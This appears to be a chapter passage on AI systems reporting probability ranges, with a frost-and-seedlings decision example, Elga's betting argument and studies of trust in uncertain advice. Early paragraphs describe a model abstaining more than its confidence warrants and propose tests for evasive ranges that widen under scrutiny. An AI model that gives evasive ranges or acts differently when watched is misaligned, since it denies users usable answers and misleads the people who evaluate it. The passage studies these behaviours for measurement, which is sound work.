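Models can be more cautious than their own uncertainty warrants. In the last part of the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. A similarly overcautious model could give a range of 20% to 80% on a question where its own estimate stays close to 60%.

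Such a range looks the same as one that comes from ignorance, so a tester has to compare it with the model's other behavior. The tester can easily ask for a point probability in a separate conversation and see whether it lies inside the range. Survey respondents' point probabilities often did not. GPT-6.1 Sol passed a similar check on Jhang's earlier question about Tomasz the birdwatcher. But this check catches careless ranges better than evasive ones, because almost any number lies inside a wide range. Comparing the two kinds of answer is more informative on tasks with known probabilities. If a model's single answers are usually within five points of the right probability while its ranges are 60 points wide, it can estimate the probability more precisely than its ranges suggest.

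Ranges should also agree across wordings. A model that gives a 20% to 30% chance that Red wins should give a 70% to 80% chance that Red does not. But a model that answers "20% to 80%" to every question would pass this check, because subtracting that range from 100% gives the same range. A better test would be to tell the model in one conversation that an expert will check its answer, and in another that nobody will. The model knows just as little in both cases, so a range that widens under scrutiny suggests evasion. Jhang's comparisons of wording and format used point probabilities and sets of five estimates, and neither he nor the other researchers above tried this with ranges.

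More evidence of the same kind should narrow a range that reflects ignorance but barely change one given to evade the question. GPT-5 mini's probability intervals passed this test in the letter-shifting task. Jhang reports a related pattern in the spread of the five estimates. After information the model had "learned", the spread narrowed by 13.3% for Gemma 4 31B and 18.4% for gpt-oss-120b. When the information came as hearsay, it widened by 7.6% and 12.2% respectively. If the models spread their estimates out of habit, the source of the information should not make this difference. However, these comparisons were exploratory, and in two OpenAI models the spread halved when Jhang stopped asking for weights. Changes in the spread may therefore be informative even though its size depends on the format.

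The most demanding test is whether the width of a range predicts what the model does next. Kumaran's two studies provide the design, and their results show that a single confidence rating does predict the model's behavior. To test ranges, the tester would pick questions whose ranges have the same midpoint, so that differences in midpoint can't explain differences in behavior. Abstaining is a poor outcome to use alone, because a model that avoids commitment will give wide ranges and also decline to answer. Looking things up better separates a lack of information from evasion, because a model that lacks information has a reason to search when its range is wide, and its range should be narrower once it has read the results. If it says "20% to 80%", skips a free search and then acts as if the chance were 60%, the range was probably evasive.

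## Whether a range helps the person who must decide

Even an honest range may make no difference to the person who receives it. Suppose Fay has $100 worth of seedlings outdoors that a frost would kill. Covering them costs $30 and saves them all. If she wants the lowest average cost, she should cover them when the chance of frost is above 30%, because leaving them uncovered then costs more than $30 on average. She asks an AI system for the chance of frost tonight, and it might give one of three answers.

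| Report | Average cost if she covers | Average cost if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $30 | $35 |
| 32% to 38% | $30 | $32 to $38 |
| 20% to 50% | $30 | $20 to $50 |

The first two answers lead to the same choice, because every probability from 32% to 38% is above 30%. Only "20% to 50%" leaves the choice unclear, since covering could, on average, save her $20 or lose her $10.

A range therefore matters to Fay only if it crosses her threshold, however wide it is. "40% to 100%" is very wide, but she should cover at any probability within it. "28% to 32%" crosses the threshold, but the wrong choice would cost her at most $2 on average. The threshold also differs between users. A neighbour whose covers cost $60 would leave his seedlings uncovered after any of the three reports in the table. A system without information about what its users have at stake can't predict whether the width will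 matter to them, which is a reason to include the range.

### Three ways to choose

Under maximin, the worst-case rule from the insurance example, Fay covers her seedlings after hearing "20% to 50%", because covering costs $30 and leaving them uncovered could cost $50 on average. She would also cover them after hearing "5% to 32%", even though covering saves only $2 on average if the chance of frost is 32% and wastes $25 on average if it is 5%. After "0% to 100%" she would pay any price below $100 to cover them. A system that gives needlessly wide ranges would make users who follow this rule overspend on precautions.

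The weighted average that described matching probabilities is also a rule for choosing, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed. If $\alpha$ is again the weight on the worst case, Fay treats leaving the seedlings uncovered as costing

$$50\alpha+20(1-\alpha)=20+30\alpha$$

dollars, so she covers them if $\alpha$ is above one third. With a weight of 0.8, the median among the students who bet on Paris temperatures, the cost is $44 and she covers. With a weight of 0.2 it is $26 and she doesn't. Two people can thus receive the same report, agree about what it means, and reasonably do different things.

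A more permissive rule rejects an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the range. Given "32% to 38%", it rejects leaving the seedlings uncovered. Given "20% to 50%", it rejects neither option, so Fay may do either. The rule can also keep an option that is never the best. Suppose a thin cloth costs $16 and saves half the seedlings. On average, it is cheaper than full covers when the chance of frost is below 28%, and cheaper than doing nothing when the chance is above 32%. With the range "20% to 50%", the rule keeps the cloth because neither alternative is better throughout the range, even though at least one is better at each probability. Isaac Levi's stricter rule keeps only options that are best under some probability in the range, so it rejects the cloth.

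All these rules assume that the range contains the right probability, but a range made from several forecasts may not. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two calibrated rain forecasters and three equally long periods. One forecaster says 1/3 in the first two periods and 2/3 in the last. The other says 2/3 in the first period and 1/3 afterwards. Both can be calibrated only if the chance of rain is 2/3 in the first period, zero in the second, and 2/3 in the third. In the second period, both say 1/3 although it never rains, so someone who pooled their answers would get a range of zero width at 33%. If the forecasts were about frost, Fay would pay for unneeded covers every night of that period.

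Guo and colleagues instead find the set of probabilities consistent with both forecasters being calibrated, and choose the actions with the best guaranteed payoff over that set. This is maximin again, but here the forecasters' calibration justifies the set.

### What further evidence is worth

Fay may also be able to find out more before she decides. Suppose the chance of frost is equally likely to be 20% or 50%, depending on whether cold air has settled in her valley, and a neighbour's thermometer would show which. Without the reading, her overall probability is 35%, so she covers at a cost of $30. With the reading, she leaves the seedlings uncovered half the time, at an average cost of $20, and covers them the other half. The reading is therefore worth

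$$30-\left(\tfrac12\times 20+\tfrac12\times 30\right)=5$$

dollars to her. If the chance is known to be 35%, a reading can't change it and is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if the chance is equally likely to be 32% or 38%, because she would cover either way.

The point probability is 35% in all three cases, but the best action differs. In the first case, an AI agent acting for Fay should ask the neighbour or run a search if doing so costs less than $5. In the other two, it should order the covers straight away. An agent that receives only "35%" from another program can't tell these cases apart.

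Real evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose a search identifies the right chance 80% of the time. After a result of "20%", Fay's probability is 26%, so she leaves the seedlings uncovered at an average cost of $26. After a result of "50%", her probability is 44%, so she covers them. Her average cost across both results is $28, and the search is worth $2. If the search were right only two thirds of the time, it would be worth nothing, since even a result of "20%" would put her probability at exactly 30%.

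All of these sums are for evidence about which chance of frost applies. Knowing for certain whether frost will come would be worth $19.50 in every case, because Fay would then pay for covers only on the 35% of nights that need them. That figure is larger because it reflects first-order uncertainty, the uncertainty about whether frost will come, which a better estimate of the probability doesn't remove.

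A range on its own sets an upper limit on the value of learning the probability. Because "20% to 50%" doesn't show how likely each end is, learning the right figure could be worth anything from nothing to about $6.67, which is its value if 20% is twice as likely as 50%. If the system adds that its best estimate is 35%, the limit falls to $5. Fay can then rule out a search that costs $10, but she can't tell whether one that costs $3 is worthwhile. She could tell from a second-order distribution if its weights were right.

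The value of evidence also depends on her decision rule. Under maximin, the neighbour's thermometer has no value to her, because in the worst case it reveals a 50% chance and she buys the covers anyway. A cautious user might therefore buy the precaution and skip an easy search that would often have shown it was unnecessary.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that no satisfactory rule for choosing with a range exists. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers two bets on an event such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone offers you A and then, as soon as you have decided, B. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather. The argument has four premises:

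1. You care only about money, know in advance that both bets are coming, and won't change your opinion about rain in between.
2. A perfectly rational person in this position takes at least one bet, because refusing both leaves her $5 worse off in every case than taking both.
3. If imprecise beliefs can be perfectly rational, there must be an acceptable rule for acting on them, and it must forbid refusing both bets.
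4. There is no such rule.

Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has point probabilities. Such a person never has reason to refuse both bets, since A is worth taking if her probability of rain is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. Suppose instead that your interval is 10% to 80%. The expected result of A then ranges from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and that of B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Under the permissive rule, you may refuse A and, a moment later, refuse B as well.

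Most of the paper defends the claim that no other rule does better. One proposal is that your beliefs narrow to fit what you have just done. After refusing A, your interval becomes 60% to 80%, so you take B. Elga objects that putting on a rain poncho would then make you confident of rain, although your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Another proposal is that refusing A commits you to a plan to take B, and a third is that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if each choice is fine. He answers both by comparing a person who is offered B after refusing A with a person who is only ever offered B. They have the same beliefs, the same money at stake, and no other concerns, so he thinks rationality can't require one to take B and leave it optional for the other.

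Levi had already accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. He saw no obligation to use the same probability in two separate choices. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with imprecise beliefs can choose reasonably over time. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem goes away if imprecise belief is a kind of vagueness. One could then say that you should definitely take at least one bet, because you should do so however your belief is made precise, even though there is no definite answer about which bet to take.

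The most successful reply, Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness*, defends maximin, and Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Suppose you follow maximin and look ahead. If you take A, you will also take B, because the two together guarantee $5 while A alone could lose $5 on average. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, because B alone could lose $7.50 on average. Taking A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so you take A and then B.

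Elga notes that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information, which is the drawback of this solution. In the earlier dilation example, a report on whether the two coins match would make you refuse a ticket with an expected profit of 10 cents. If you could buy the ticket only after the report, you would pay up to 10 cents not to hear it.

Elga's argument is about what a perfectly rational person believes, so it doesn't settle what an AI system should report. Fay could accept his conclusion, form a point probability of her own, and still want to know that the system's estimate might move to 20% or 50% after a phone call. The bets do give her a reason to consider linked choices together.

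### Taking the midpoint

A simpler objection is that people who need one number will take the middle of the range anyway. Fay would turn "20% to 50%" into 35% and cover her seedlings, as she would have if she had heard "35%". Elga adds that always using the midpoint defeats the purpose of having a range. If your interval for an event is 10% to 80%, you would value a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens at exactly $45, which is as precise as the point probability you were unwilling to give.

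In his corrections, Elga credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with showing that someone who follows the rule may also bet in ways that no point probabilities would justify. For example, someone who knows nothing about the teams in a league match might give each of the three possible results a chance of 0% to 100%. If she is offered a ticket on each result that pays $1 if it happens, and values each ticket separately by the midpoint of its range, she will pay up to 50 cents for each, or $1.50 for a set that is certain to pay exactly $1.

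The objection is right if Fay must choose immediately and can't learn more. But she can ask about the thermometer, and a bare "35%" gives her no reason to. The midpoint of a range may also differ from the system's best estimate. Suppose that estimate is 35%, but the system reports only "5% to 45%" because there is a small chance that cloud will keep the valley warm. Fay takes the midpoint, 25%, and leaves the seedlings uncovered, although the 35% estimate favours covering them. She would have avoided this mistake if the system had reported "About 35%, possibly anywhere from 5% to 45%".

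### How readers respond to ranges

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will lose them trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

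| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Estimate only | With range | With sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The sentence clearly lowered trust in the number, while the range made no statistically significant difference. In the four online experiments combined, ranges did lower trust in the numbers slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.55 for sentences, but barely changed trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. They saw the figure as a little less certain than other readers did but trusted it about as much.

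*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, published by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons in 2018, reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast uncertain events with the help of an advisor. Participants rated advisors lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving ranges or numerical probabilities. When choosing between two advisors, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception. People disliked it when an advisor who seemed confident added "probably".

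People also follow advice that comes with a range. Gaertig and Simmons report 12 later studies in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (2023). In these, 17,615 people made predictions, mostly about American sports, and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human advisor. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two teams would score 30 to 60 points in total. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. In all but one study, those who saw a range followed the advice more often, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range may show people that their own guess is unreasonable.

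Ranges made advice more persuasive whether or not the advice was good, so a range from an AI system might make people more likely to follow bad advice as well as good. Language models' intervals for quantities are also usually too narrow.

It is also unclear whether readers notice how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide, and the width had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. In the advice studies, showing people a 75% or a 95% interval made no difference. Fay can't use a reported range properly unless she notices where its ends lie. But these participants had no threshold to compare the ends with, so they had less reason to look. The ranges were also for quantities such as points scored, and people may find a range of probabilities harder to interpret.

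### Advice from AI systems

Recent experiments with AI advice mostly show people a confidence score or a verbal hedge rather than a probability interval, and the results are mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the system's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answer, and that its effect depended on the quality of the explanation. It also cites a 2021 paper by Umang Bhatt and colleagues for the view that a point estimate with an interval leads to better decisions than a point estimate alone.

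*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews other experiments that suggest why the benefits vary. In one, showing the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, the AI's stated confidence changed people's beliefs about whether it was right, but the accuracy they had observed had more effect on whether they accepted its answers. Hedging made people generally less willing to accept answers without improving accuracy.

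Stated certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it did not. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice made people say "I don't know" less often and lowered their share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. Raising the stakes didn't significantly change either effect. A wide range might remind people that they can say they don't know.

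Fay benefits most from a range if it prompts her to check further, and one experiment raises doubts about whether that happens. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links before answering. Some saw no uncertainty information, some one score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some uncertain words shaded in red.

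Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. A score for the whole answer, or for each step, made people less confident in their own answers without increasing agreement. Scores for each step also led people to do less outside checking, as if the uncertainty display could replace it. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard.

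A better test of ranges would give people decisions like Fay's. They would see "35%", "32% to 38%" or "20% to 50%" and could pay $2 to learn the probability more exactly before choosing. If people understand ranges, they should buy the information mainly in the third case. Researchers could measure how much money the range saved people, which is closer to what users need than a measure of how much they trusted it.

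### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has long used separate scales to report how likely something is and how good the evidence is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules. Each term on the likelihood scale stands for a probability interval, so it can be applied to Fay's decision.

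| Term | Probability | Fay's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Cover |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Cover |
| Likely | 66–100% | Cover |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Cover |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Open |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Don't cover |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Don't cover |

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree. The guidance says that a confidence level is not a probability, and it tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Under these rules, the coin forecaster could use that phrase, but the forecaster who has never heard of Red or Blue would have to say that the evidence is limited.

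Mastrandrea and colleagues also say that authors should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence in it is high or very high, but the panel's reports have included findings such as "very unlikely" with "medium confidence". A decision-maker may not know whether this means that the chance is below 10%, or that it is probably below 10% but might be 20%.

Even the panel's own authors don't treat the two scales as separate. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked them what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely" when each term was paired with high or medium confidence. For "likely", 50% of the ranges fell within the official interval when confidence was high, but only 18% when it was medium. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. With medium confidence, the ranges were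 about 3 percentage points wider and their ends were closer to 50%.

Under the guidance, this is a mistake, because "likely" means 66–100% at every confidence level. It is also a sensible way to read the two scales together, since weaker evidence is a reason to take a wider range of probabilities seriously, but each reader has to guess how much wider. Kause and colleagues cite interviews in which some authors treated the two scales as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a judgement of the likelihood estimate's quality. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later reports by the panel, notes criticism that authors had applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear.

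*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) found that printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the official meanings and helped them distinguish the terms, with similar patterns in every language tested. The psychologist David Budescu, who worked on that study, proposed to the panel in 2016 that authors also be free to narrow the standard interval when the evidence allows it. "Likely" would mean 60% to 85% by default, but an author with better evidence could write "Likely (65%-75%)". The same idea would help Fay with "unlikely", the one term that leaves her undecided. It covers 0% to 33%, but given "unlikely (10% to 20%)", she would know to leave the seedlings uncovered.
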